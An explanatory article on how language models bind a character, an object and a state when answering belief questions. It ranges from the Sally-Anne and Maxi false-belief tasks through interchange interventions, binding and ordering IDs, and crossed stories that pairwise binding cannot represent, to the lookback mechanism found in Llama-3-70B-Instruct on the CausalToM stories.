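# How language models bind a character, an object and a state when answering questions about beliefs

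## Why a belief question joins a character, an object and a state

Belief tracking means working out from a text what each character believes to be true. Large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this when they answer questions about stories. For example, in one story Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see the other. The answer to "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" is beer. If the question is about the cup instead, Bob has no belief to report because he could not see Carla fill it.

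In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used a slightly longer version of this story, set in a restaurant, to study what happens inside a model when it answers. Their prompt states that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action, and that the model should answer "unknown" when the character has no belief about the container. Under these rules the story has four possible questions, and the answer to each depends on both the character and the object. The answer is beer for Bob and the bottle, coffee for Carla and the cup, and "unknown" for the two mixed combinations. The name "Bob" alone leaves the answer open between beer and "unknown", and the word "cup" alone leaves it open between coffee and "unknown".

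A character, an object and a state that belong together in a story, such as Bob, the bottle and beer, form a triple. The state can be the object's contents, colour or location. A belief question names the character and the object, and the model has to return the state. To do so, it needs some internal record that the three belong together, which researchers call a binding.

### The false-belief task

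Psychologists asked children questions about beliefs long before anyone asked language models. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983 as a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, know or want. In their story, a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue box and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a green box. The child has to say where Maxi will look for it. The right answer is the blue box, although the chocolate is no longer there. Maxi is the character, the chocolate is the object and its location is the state.

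PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an online entry that reproduces the study's abstract, gives the results for two such stories. None of the children aged three to four pointed to the original location in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. When children aged four to six answered wrongly, they had forgotten the original location in only about 20% of cases. Most of them remembered it but did not give it as the place where Maxi would look.

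Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the task in 1985 for a study of autistic children. In their version, Sally puts an object away and leaves, and Anne moves it before Sally returns. Bloom and German (2000) call this the standard version and point out that it is difficult even for a child who understands that beliefs can be false. The child has to follow the actions of two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen Anne move the object, and remember both where the object was and where it is now. A child who fails at any of these steps can give a wrong answer.

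The same ambiguity affects tests on language models. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review results for two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one evaluation, a research assistant wrote forty new false-belief stories so that the model could not have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman found that GPT-3.5 often failed after small changes to the stories, such as making a mislabelled bag of popcorn transparent so that the protagonist could see what was inside. A later analysis attributed many of these errors to gaps in what the models had learned about the world, such as the fact that people can see through a transparent bag, rather than to a failure to represent beliefs. It is hard to choose between these explanations from answers alone, which is one reason to study the model's internal state.

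### Knowledge, ignorance and false belief

The experiments on language models distinguish three relations a character can have to a fact. The table shows them with Bob as the character. The third row adds to the story that Carla secretly empties Bob's bottle and fills it with tea.

| Case | What happens | Bob's belief | Actual contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Bob fills the bottle with beer | beer | beer |
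| Ignorance | Carla fills the cup with coffee, unseen by Bob | none ("unknown") | coffee |
| False belief | Bob fills the bottle with beer, then Carla secretly replaces it with tea | beer | tea |

Questions about knowledge are weak evidence of belief tracking, because a model that ignores Bob and reports the actual contents will get them right. For this reason, *Training Syntax to Enhance Theory of Mind in Children with ASD* uses true-belief items only as fillers and leaves them out of its measure of theory of mind.

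A model that reports the actual contents will fail questions about both ignorance and false belief, but only the false-belief questions require it to attribute a specific wrong belief. Psychologists also test the two separately. *Young Children's Understanding of Teaching and Learning and Their Theory of Mind* describes a task in which a child learns that a plain drawer holds a toy dog, then has to say whether Polly, who has never looked inside, knows what it holds. The correct answer is no, and the child can give it without attributing any particular belief to Polly. In the matching false-belief task, a plaster box turns out to contain a toy pig, and the child has to recognize that someone who has never looked inside would expect plasters.

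When a question tests ignorance, no triple in the story matches the character and object it asks about. When a question tests false belief, the story includes two states for the same object, and the language model has to return the one the character believes. The restaurant story covers only knowledge and ignorance, since each container is filled once and nobody is misled. It can therefore be used to study how a model connects Bob, the bottle and beer, but not how it keeps beer apart from tea when both have been in the same bottle.

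### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then revises that vector in a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind all the models discussed here, each layer adds something to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total is the residual stream. If $r_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for token $t$ when it enters layer $\ell$, then

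$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}.$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so later layers can still recover what an early layer added at the token "beer".

Each layer has many attention heads, and every head works in the same way. It multiplies the residual vector of the current token by one learned matrix to produce a query. It multiplies the vectors of the available tokens by two other matrices to produce a key and a value for each. The head then compares the query $q_t$ with each key $k_s$ and turns the result into a weight:

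$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_t^{\top} k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key. A close match gives a large weight. Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to their weights, passes the sum through one more matrix and writes the result into the current token's residual stream. The query and the keys thus determine where information comes from, and the values determine what the head copies.

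In the restaurant prompt, the last token before the answer is the colon after the word "Answer". The model could produce "beer" by forming a query at that colon that matches the key at "beer" better than the one at "coffee". Prakash and colleagues use the term "lookback" for this type of retrieval, in which a later token reads information stored at an earlier one.

A token's vector can depend only on that token and the tokens before it. The story comes before the question, so what the model stores at "beer" about Bob and the bottle cannot depend on which question follows. Proposed forms for this information include binding IDs, which are vectors that mark an entity and its attribute as belonging together, and ordering IDs, which encode whether an item came first or second of its kind.

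### Interchange interventions

A vector can contain information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the vector and check whether the answer changes. In an interchange intervention, they replace part of the model's internal state on one input with the same part from a second input.

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) have a model read that Anna believes the cup is blue. The model completes a sentence about what Anna thinks with "blue". The researchers also run the model on a second item, whose colour is red. They take one part of the vector at the point where the model answers in the second run and copy it to the same point in the first run. With no other change, the model now answers "red" in the first run.

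The part that they copied is a subspace, a small set of directions in the vector. A three-number vector gives the idea. Suppose the original run produces $h_o = (3, 1, 5)$, the second run produces $h_c = (7, 2, 9)$, and the colour sits in the first number. The swap gives $(7, 1, 5)$. In general, if the matrix $P$ keeps the chosen directions and removes all others, then

$$h_{\text{new}} = P h_c + (I - P)\, h_o.$$

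In a real model the relevant directions seldom line up with single coordinates of a vector, so researchers must search for them. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains a common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), which Steele and colleagues also use. DAS rotates both vectors, swaps a few coordinates and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation until the swaps change the output as predicted, while the language model stays fixed. Prakash and colleagues instead compute the main directions of variation across 500 stored vectors and train a mask to select some of them.

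A single swap from blue to red does not show whether the subspace contains the colour word itself or a reference to the word's place in the text. Stories with different words can distinguish the two. If the second story mentions drinks that are not in the original, copying a word should make the model answer with a new drink, while copying a reference such as "the first drink in the story" should make it answer with a drink from the original story.

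To make such predictions exact, researchers write their hypothesis as a small program, which they call a high-level causal model. Its variables stand for things like the position of the character in the story. They then change a variable in the program, make the corresponding swap in the language model and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of cases in which the outputs agree:

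$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the model gives the program's answer}}{\text{all swaps}}.$$

Prakash and colleagues use 80 pairs of stories in each experiment, so agreement on 72 of them would give an IIA of 0.90. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness, meaning a hypothesis can fit a model to a greater or lesser degree.

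### What a high score shows

A high IIA is evidence that the swapped part of the vector can control the answer in the predicted way, at that token and layer and on stories like those in the test. It is weaker evidence about what the model does when nobody intervenes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show why with a network of three hidden units. Given an input $x$, the network computes the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and then the output

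$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero. If the original input is 3 and the second input is 5, swapping the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. But swapping along the direction that mixes the first and second units equally changes $(3, 0, 3)$ to $(4, 1, 3)$, and the output is again $2 \cdot 1 + 3 = 5$. This swap uses the difference between the inputs in the first unit to change the second unit, which is normally zero. Both swaps give the same output, so the output alone doesn't show which direction the network actually uses. The labels are partly arbitrary in so small a network, because a rotation of the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions.

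They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the right continuation is "Mary". Swapping one direction in the MLP of layer 8 reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, although swapping that MLP's entire activation did not reduce it at all. When the researchers removed the component of the direction that could not reach the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same removal only lowered the reduction from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

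Makelov and colleagues argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to this illusion, which is somewhat reassuring for the belief experiments, which mostly intervene there. Researchers using IIA would also have had some warning in the GPT-2 case, because the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers outright, against 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They would have had no warning from IIA in the three-unit network.

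The search for a subspace can also mislead. Steele and colleagues warn that a subspace that passes the swap test may be only "an expressive fit", citing *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). Success is weaker evidence about the model when the search has more freedom. They therefore allow only linear maps, compare each effect with that of a random subspace and score the swaps on items that the search did not use. For the subspaces that select between belief and reality, they also remove the subspace during ordinary runs, with nothing imported from a second input, to check that the model relies on it.

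More than one hypothesis may fit the results, even with a sound subspace and a perfect score. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that IIA uses only the high-level model's output and ignores its variables and mechanisms. In the restaurant story, one program could store triples and look up the character and the object together. Another could store only pairs, linking Bob and the bottle each to beer, and Carla and the cup each to coffee. It would look up the character and the object separately, then answer with the drink if both lookups return the same one and "unknown" if they don't. Both programs answer all four questions correctly. A high IIA for the triple program is evidence against the pair program only if the two programs give different answers under some of the swaps.

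## Pairwise binding accounts and the stories they cannot represent

Like the pair program for the restaurant story, the first accounts of binding in language models described links between two things, such as a person and a country, or an object and a box. These accounts date from 2023 and 2024 and are based on models that are now old, but many of the ideas in later work on beliefs come from them. They don't work well for stories in which the same characters, objects and states recur in different combinations.

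### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. To answer "Bangkok" when asked which city Bob lives in, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model attaches one abstract label, a binding ID, to both Alice and France, and another to both Bob and Thailand. When the question names Bob, the model finds the country whose ID matches his.

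They also proposed a simple form for these labels. If $e$ is an entity, $a$ an attribute and $k$ the number of the pair, counting from 0, then the model represents them as

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Here $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ encode the content, such as "Alice" or "France", and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the ID vectors. An entity and an attribute belong together when they have the same $k$.

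If this is right, the content and the ID should be separable. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the vectors at "France" with those at the first country in a different text. The model then gave the capital of the new country when asked about Alice, and its answers about Bob stayed the same. They also altered the position information so that the two countries seemed to have traded places in the text. This had little effect beyond a general preference for whichever country came later, so the model was not relying on word positions to match people with countries.

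The additive formula also predicts that adding the difference $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$ at the first country and subtracting it at the second should exchange the two IDs and leave the countries themselves unchanged. The researchers tested this with an estimate of the difference averaged over 500 samples. In LLaMA-30b, accuracy on the original text fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, so the model now gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Exchanging the IDs of the two people had the same effect. When the researchers exchanged both sets of IDs, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to 97% or more. Using random vectors of the same length instead changed almost nothing.

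The IDs also carried over between tasks. When Feng and Steinhardt removed the ID differences in a task with three people and three countries, the model's accuracy fell to about 33%, the level expected from guessing. They then put in differences estimated from other texts. Accuracy rose to 80% with differences from texts about people's favourite foods and to 71% with differences from texts about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with differences from the original task. The exchanges worked better in larger LLaMA and Pythia models than in smaller ones.

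But models don't always use binding IDs. In a multiple-choice task where each letter stood for "Positive" or "Negative", the model tulu-13b stored the letter and its meaning together at the end of the option. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding, because the model links the two items without an abstract label.

### Ordering IDs

Alice and France share a binding ID, but they are also the first person and the first country in the text, so the ID might encode their order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui looked for such a code, which they call an ordering ID, in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024). Their texts listed seven objects in seven boxes, starting with the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H. The model had to complete a sentence about what one box contains.

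They collected the vectors at the box's letter in that last sentence and used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which vectors vary most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction arranged the boxes by their order in the text. They then moved the vector for the first box along it:

$$x^{*} = x + \alpha B^{\top}(Bx + \beta v).$$

The matrix $B$ projects the vector $x$ into the subspace, $v$ is the size of one step, $\beta$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ scales the whole edit. In one text, the model answered "coffee" for Box Z before the edit. It answered "stone" after one step, "map" after two, and "map" again after three, instead of the coat in the fourth box. The next three steps gave the contents of the fifth, sixth and seventh boxes. Dai and colleagues explain that the answer repeated because each place in the order covers a range of values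 along the direction, so a step can be too short to leave that range.

Adding words at the start of the text moved every box to a later token without changing the order. The value along the direction hardly correlated with the number of added words, so it does not encode token position. It also encodes little about binding. When the researchers rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes came in the same order but were unrelated, the values for objects and boxes still correlated strongly, only slightly less than before. In texts of this kind, the model may therefore link the coffee to Box Z only because the coffee is the first object and Box Z is the first box.

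Dai and colleagues found similar directions in Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models. But they changed vectors only in the final sentence, so their results do not show how a model records order while it reads the list.

### Networks trained on pairs alone

Pretrained models have seen so much text that it is hard to say why they bind items in this way. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences of two entity-attribute pairs and a query. For example, the answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall", although the real sequences used arbitrary tokens. At the query, they subtracted the average vector for entities in one pair, added the average vector for entities in the other, and measured the flip rate, which is the share of answers that switched to the other attribute. They computed the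 averages from half of the entities and tested them on the other half, so the vectors could not depend on particular words.

The flip rate was close to 100% in most conditions, but it was only 23% when the vocabulary had five tokens and 44% when every token in training served only as an entity or only as an attribute. Li and Webb conclude that varied data leads networks to develop binding IDs. The results are also consistent with an ordering ID, because the pair IDs in their task coincide with first and second place.

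A plain MLP with no attention also reached a flip rate of 100%. It has no queries and keys to compare, so a high flip rate does not by itself show that a model retrieves the attribute through attention. How the MLP does this is unknown. In the transformer, Li and Webb found that two heads in the first layer read the ID, while heads in several later layers fetched the attribute.

### A crossed story

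Unlike any of these texts, the following story contains words that belong with different partners on different occasions. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the studies. Anna and Ben each looked at a cup and a box, at different times, and someone repainted both objects in between. The table gives the colour each person last saw.

| | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | blue | red |
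| Ben | red | blue |

The story has four true triples: Anna-cup-blue, Anna-box-red, Ben-cup-red and Ben-box-blue. Suppose a model keeps only the pairs. Each character goes with both objects and both colours, and each object goes with both colours, so all twelve possible pairs occur. These pairs are consistent with all $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ possible triples, including the four false ones, such as Anna-cup-red.

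Swapping red and blue throughout the story produces a second story with exactly the same twelve pairs, but the correct answer to every question is reversed. A model that has kept only the pairs therefore cannot distinguish the two stories, however it uses those pairs.

One might hope to rescue the pairs by giving them different strengths. Suppose the model answers by adding up the support that each colour gets from the character and from the object. Let $u$ be how much more a character supports blue than red, and $w$ the same for an object. Correct answers require

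$$u_{\text{Anna}} + w_{\text{cup}} > 0, \qquad u_{\text{Ben}} + w_{\text{box}} > 0,$$
$$u_{\text{Anna}} + w_{\text{box}} < 0, \qquad u_{\text{Ben}} + w_{\text{cup}} < 0.$$

The two sums in the first line add up to the same total as the two in the second line. That total would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. With well-chosen strengths, the model could get at most three of the four questions right.

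Pairs are enough to represent the story with Bob and Carla. Bob's pairs are Bob-bottle, bottle-beer and Bob-beer, and Carla's are Carla-cup, cup-coffee and Carla-coffee. These pairs allow exactly two triples, Bob-bottle-beer and Carla-cup-coffee, and both are true.

A story can also be partly crossed. If Anna last saw the cup red and the box blue, and Ben last saw the cup blue, the story has three true triples. The pairs Anna-cup, cup-blue and Anna-blue each come from a different triple, but together they also fit the false triple Anna-cup-blue. This one false triple is enough to make it ambiguous what color Anna thinks the cup is, because the pairs fit both red and blue.

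### When pairs are enough

Database designers face the same problem when they split a large table into smaller ones. Let $R$ be a table with columns for character, object and state. They can split it into three two-column tables and then combine these again in a natural join, which keeps every triple whose pairs all appear in the smaller tables. The join always returns the original rows, and it may add false ones. The split is safe when

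$$R = R_{CO} \bowtie R_{OS} \bowtie R_{CS},$$

that is, when no triple outside the table has all three of its pairs inside it. For Bob and Carla both sides have two rows. For the crossed story the left side has four rows and the right side has eight.

*Logical reduction of relations* (Koshkin, 2024) reviews conditions under which such a split works. The simplest is that one column is a key, like an ID column in a database, so its value determines the rest of the row. In the restaurant story every column is a key, since "Bob", "bottle" and "beer" each occur in only one triple. In the crossed story no column is a key. Anna and the cup together determine the colour, but neither does so alone.

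Koshkin also proves that almost no relations on large domains can be split this way. The result counts every possible table, though, and ordinary stories are far from random. Many stories have a key, because people tend to do different things with different objects. Many test texts do too. In some of the lists that Dai and colleagues used, one box held several objects, but each object was in only one box and so served as a key.

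Keys also limit what an early test with three roles can show. In an appendix, Feng and Steinhardt describe texts that give a person's name, country and hobby, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts." Their four-sentence example crosses two names (Carol and Samuel) with two countries (Italy and Japan), but each sentence gives a different hobby, so the hobby is a key. The experiments were simpler, because the researchers kept one role the same, so that both people came from Italy, for instance, and exchanged the IDs of the other two. Exchanging the IDs for only one role reduced accuracy on the original text to 3% or less in all six arrangements, and exchanging both together restored it to at least 99%. When everyone came from Italy, the model could ignore the country and match names with hobbies.

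### False belief as a three-place relation

Some psychologists have argued that false beliefs are hard for young children because they involve three things at once. The idea comes from a general theory of mental effort in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, where Halford, Wilson and Phillips measure the difficulty of a task by the number of variables a person has to relate at the same time. "Larger than" relates two things, while addition relates three, such as 3, 2 and 5. The paper puts the limit for adults at about four.

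Halford and Andrews (2014), in *Three-year-olds' theories of mind are symbolic but of low complexity*, apply this to a task in which someone moves a toy while an observer is away. They say the child has to relate three variables: the toy's first location, the nature of the change and where the observer thinks the toy is. Children can relate two variables from about 18 months but three only from about five years, which is roughly when they pass the task.

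The main evidence comes from three studies with children aged three to five. Andrews, Halford and colleagues (2003), in *Theory of Mind and Relational Complexity*, compared children's performance on theory-of-mind tasks and on tasks that had different content but also involved relating two or three variables. Performance on the other tasks accounted for more than 80% of the age-related variance in theory of mind. The three-variable items still predicted theory of mind after the researchers controlled for age and the two-variable items. These results are correlational, and children who do well on three-variable tasks may also be ahead in other ways that affect theory of mind.

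Halford and Andrews also use the theory to explain a result from Rhodes and Brandone. When an observer was wrong about where a toy was, three-year-olds could open the door she would come through to fetch it, but they did no better than chance when asked where she thought it was. Rhodes and Brandone attributed this to a difference between implicit and explicit understanding. Halford and Andrews reply that the door task needs only two variables, where the observer last saw the toy and where she will go. The children had also answered spoken questions about the toy's locations and what the observer saw, so neither missing facts nor a general difficulty with language explains their failure on the belief question.

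The broader theory has drawn several objections. Pascual-Leone (1998), in *To appraise developmental difficulty or mental demand, relational complexity is not enough*, offers counterexamples from proportions, balance-scale problems and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. *Can we measure working memory without contamination from knowledge* (1998) points out that the effects of complexity and expertise are hard to separate. Heath and Hayes (1998) question how representative the evidence is. All three predate the false-belief studies of 2003, so they bear on those studies only indirectly. A more direct problem is that even toddlers, long before the age of five, can pass a traditional false-belief task when experimenters reduce its overall processing demands.

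A task with three variables need not require a stored triple, and the three variables in this theory are not a character, an object and a state. Halford and colleagues note that some relations between three things break down into pairs, such as "a is larger than b, which is larger than c". The story of Maxi and the chocolate also breaks down into pairs. Maxi believes that the chocolate is in the blue box, and his mother knows that it is in the green one. Because the story has only one object, the pairs Maxi-blue box and mother-green box are enough to answer both questions. A model could pass the classic task with pairwise binding and still fail on the crossed story.

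### Ways to store a triple

A model that answers correctly about the crossed story must track which three items go together or be able to work it out. The table compares five ways it might do this, using the question "What colour does Anna believe the cup is?"

| What the model stores | Crossed story | How it finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate links between pairs | fails | Find the colours linked to Anna and those linked to the cup, and keep any that appear in both sets |
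| One fixed index per entity | fails | Find the colour with the same index as Anna or the cup |
| One index per event, shared by its three items | works | Find the event that involves both Anna and the cup, then the colour with the same index |
| An address made of two indices, with the state as payload | works | Combine Anna's index with the cup's and find the colour stored at that address |
| No triple, only the text | works if the details of the text remain available | Find what the story tells about Anna, then the cup within it, then its colour |

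Fixed indices fail if items that belong together must share one. Anna would share an index with the cup and blue, and also with the box and red, so all five would have the same index. Ben would have it too, because he saw the same objects and colours, and the index could not distinguish any of them. Numbering each kind of item in order of appearance avoids this problem but gives wrong answers. Anna, the cup and blue would each have index 1, and Ben, the box and red would each have index 2. A model that selects the colour with Anna's index will answer "blue" for the box as well as the cup. A model that uses the object's index will answer "blue" for the cup even when the question is about Ben. Either model gets two of the four questions right.

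An event index works because it supplies the missing key. The model numbers the four triples and links each character, object and colour to the number of its event, so every link is still a pair. Koshkin traces this device to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who called it hypostatic abstraction. Koshkin shows that it reduces every relation on an infinite domain to relations between at most two things, but it can fail on a finite domain.

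To see how a model could search by event, number the true triples 1 to 4 in the order given above and let $b_1$ to $b_4$ be their index vectors, of length one and at right angles to each other. Anna takes part in events 1 and 2, and the cup in events 1 and 3. If the model averages the indices for each and adds the results, it gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(b_1 + b_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(b_1 + b_3) = b_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}b_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}b_3.$$

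This vector matches event 1 twice as well as it matches events 2 and 3, and it does not match event 4 at all. The model can then look for the colour with index $b_1$, which is blue. The method depends on the index vectors being easy to tell apart. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs nearly identical binding vectors, accuracy on two-choice questions fell to about 50%.

Halford and colleagues discuss event indices as a solution to a similar ambiguity. If a memory records that John and Tom love someone and that Mary and Wendy are loved, it does not record whom John loves. Numbering the two cases solves this, but the numbers don't identify who is involved, so finding John may require searching every case. This search is less of a problem for a transformer, because an attention head compares its query with all earlier tokens at once. The alternative Halford and colleagues propose is to bind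 all the parts of a case into one unit, which takes more computation as the number of parts grows.

A two-index address does something similar at the token for the state. Characters and objects are indexed separately, and the first "blue" in the story stores the combination "character 1, object 1". The fixed indices that failed on their own work here because two of them are stored together at one token. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* proposes an address of this form for the restaurant story, and *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a version with one index for the entity and another for the relation. A model could also store the words "Anna" and "cup" themselves at "blue", which would be direct binding with three roles.

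Even this scheme makes the crossed story harder than the restaurant story. Suppose each matching index adds 1 to the attention score between a query and a key. The question about Anna and the cup gives the correct "blue" a score of 2, each of the two "red" tokens a score of 1, and the other "blue" a score of 0. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so blue receives $e^2 + e^0 \approx 8.4$ and red receives $2e \approx 5.4$, which gives blue only 61% of the total. If each match adds 3 instead, blue's share rises to 91%. A model with the right addresses can therefore still make mistakes if it does not separate full matches from partial ones sharply enough.

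The two working indices also differ in how easily the model can use them to answer other questions. With an event index, the model can find any one item from the other two in the same way, so "Who believes the cup is blue?" is no harder than the question about the colour. With a two-index address, the model has to find the token that carries both the cup's index and the colour blue, then convert the character index at that token into the name "Anna".

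A model that stores no triple has to search the story after reading the question. The computation at the tokens after the story would have to find Anna, then the cup in what the story says about her, and then the cup's colour. Each step that depends on the previous one needs a later layer, so the model's depth limits how many steps the search can have.

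## How models track beliefs when neither character sees the other

Prakash and colleagues proposed the two-index address to explain how a model answers questions about the restaurant story. They released the study as a preprint in 2025 and published the final version in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Most of the experiments use Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model that Meta released in 2024. In the stories covered here, neither character sees what the other does.

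### The CausalToM stories

The researchers wrote their own dataset, CausalToM, because existing tests of theory of mind didn't suit interchange interventions. These interventions need two stories that differ in one chosen respect, and the model has to answer questions about both correctly. Most existing tests were too hard for the models. BigToM was easy enough, but the events in its stories depend on one another. In one story, someone opens a gate, which releases water and causes a flood. If the gate stays closed in the second version, the flood no longer makes sense.

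In CausalToM stories, each part can change without affecting the rest. Two characters work in a busy restaurant. The first grabs an opaque container and fills it with something, and then the second does the same with another container. The researchers choose the characters from a list of 103, the containers (objects) from a list of 21 and the contents (states) from a list of 23. They use four story templates, three of which state who can see whom. Each template allows the same four questions. For each experiment, the researchers drew 80 pairs of stories at random.

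In the prompt, six numbered instructions come before the story. The first five set out the rules for beliefs and for answering "unknown", and the last forbids answering with a container or a character. The model therefore has to apply a stated rule for when someone counts as having a belief, rather than work one out for itself.

### Accuracy by model

The researchers tested 15 models on ten sets of 100 questions each. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. "Instruct" and "it" mark models that were trained further to follow instructions.

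| Model | Without visibility sentences | With visibility sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.0 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8 | 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6 | 29.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.9 | 8.5 |
| Llama-2-13b | 32.8 | 11.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B-Instruct | 52.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.5 | 43.3 |
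| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2 | 91.2 |
| Gemma-3-27b-it | 52.7 | 38.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 81.4 | 67.9 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3 | 97.0 |

If the four questions come up equally often, a model that always answers "unknown" gets 50% of them right. Without visibility sentences, six of the 15 models scored below 50%, and two others scored only slightly above it. Some of the low scores may have little to do with beliefs. Llama-2-7b scored 1.1%, much less than it would get by picking at random from the two drinks and "unknown", so it was probably not answering in the required form.

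Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. Without visibility sentences, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better than Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which is more than fifty times larger. Training to follow instructions raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 28.0% to 94.8%, but Llama-3-8B's only from 29.7% to 34.9%.

Three models scored above 80% in both columns: Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The researchers chose these for the internal experiments. They also removed every story that the model answered wrongly, so the experiments describe only how it retrieves the right state. They don't break the scores down by question, so the scores don't show what kind of mistakes Llama-3-70B-Instruct makes. It might give Bob's drink when asked about Carla, which would be role confusion, or it might answer "unknown" when Carla does have a belief.

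### From the question to the drink

Prakash and colleagues give this account of how the model answers the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" in the story of Bob's beer and Carla's coffee.

As the model reads the story, it gives each character, object and state an ordering ID. Bob, the bottle and beer come first in their categories, and Carla, the cup and coffee come second. The model then copies the character and object IDs to the token for the matching drink, so "beer" holds the address "character 1, object 1" and "coffee" holds "character 2, object 2". Each token also holds the drink's own ordering ID.

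When the model reaches the question, it gives "Carla" and "cup" the ordering IDs they had in the story. It copies both IDs to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer", where they form the pointer "character 2, object 2". In the binding lookback, an attention head at the colon compares this pointer with the addresses at the two drinks and finds a match at "coffee". The head then retrieves the ordering ID of "coffee", "state 2", rather than the word itself.

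A second retrieval, the answer lookback, finds the word. "State 2" now serves as a pointer, which matches the same ID at the token "coffee", and this time the payload is the word itself. The two lookbacks can be written as

$$(q_c, q_o) = (2, 2) \;\longrightarrow\; s = 2 \;\longrightarrow\; \text{"coffee"},$$

where $q_c$ and $q_o$ are the ordering IDs of the character and the object in the question and $s$ is that of the state. Programmers call this a double pointer, because following the first reference leads to a second one.

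Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model learns to store information with an address because it processes the story before it reaches the question. They also distinguish lookbacks from induction heads, which help models continue repeated text. An induction head relies on information passed from one token to the next. In a lookback, the model copies the same information both to the token that holds the payload and to the token that will later retrieve it.

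Prakash and colleagues note on the project's website that some of them had already found a step similar to the answer lookback in earlier work on how models track which object is in which box. The new proposals are the address with two IDs and the binding lookback that uses it.

### Tracing where the information goes

Before testing the algorithm, the researchers traced which tokens matter at which layers. They asked about Bob in a story about David and Carla, so the right answer was "unknown". They ran the model on the same story with Bob in David's place and copied the vectors for the name from this run into the first. At some tokens and layers, this changed the answer to "beer". They did the same for objects and states.

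Information about the character and the object moved from the story to the last token, where information about the drink replaced it in later layers. The information about the drink seemed to come directly from the drink's token in the story. This fits the proposed algorithm, but it also fits many others. The experiment shows where information about Bob matters, but not whether that information is his name, his place in the order or something else.

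### Swaps at the last token

The researchers used pairs of stories for which the algorithm predicts a distinctive answer to find out what the vectors contain. Several of the experiments use the following pair.

| | First sentence | Second sentence | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Bob, bottle, beer | Carla, cup, coffee | Carla, cup | coffee |
| Second story | Carla, cup, tea | Bob, bottle, water | Carla, cup | tea |

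In one experiment, the researchers copied the last token's vector from the second story's run into the original run, one layer at a time. If the vector contains the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contains only the ordering ID "state 1", the model should retrieve the first drink in the original story and answer "beer".

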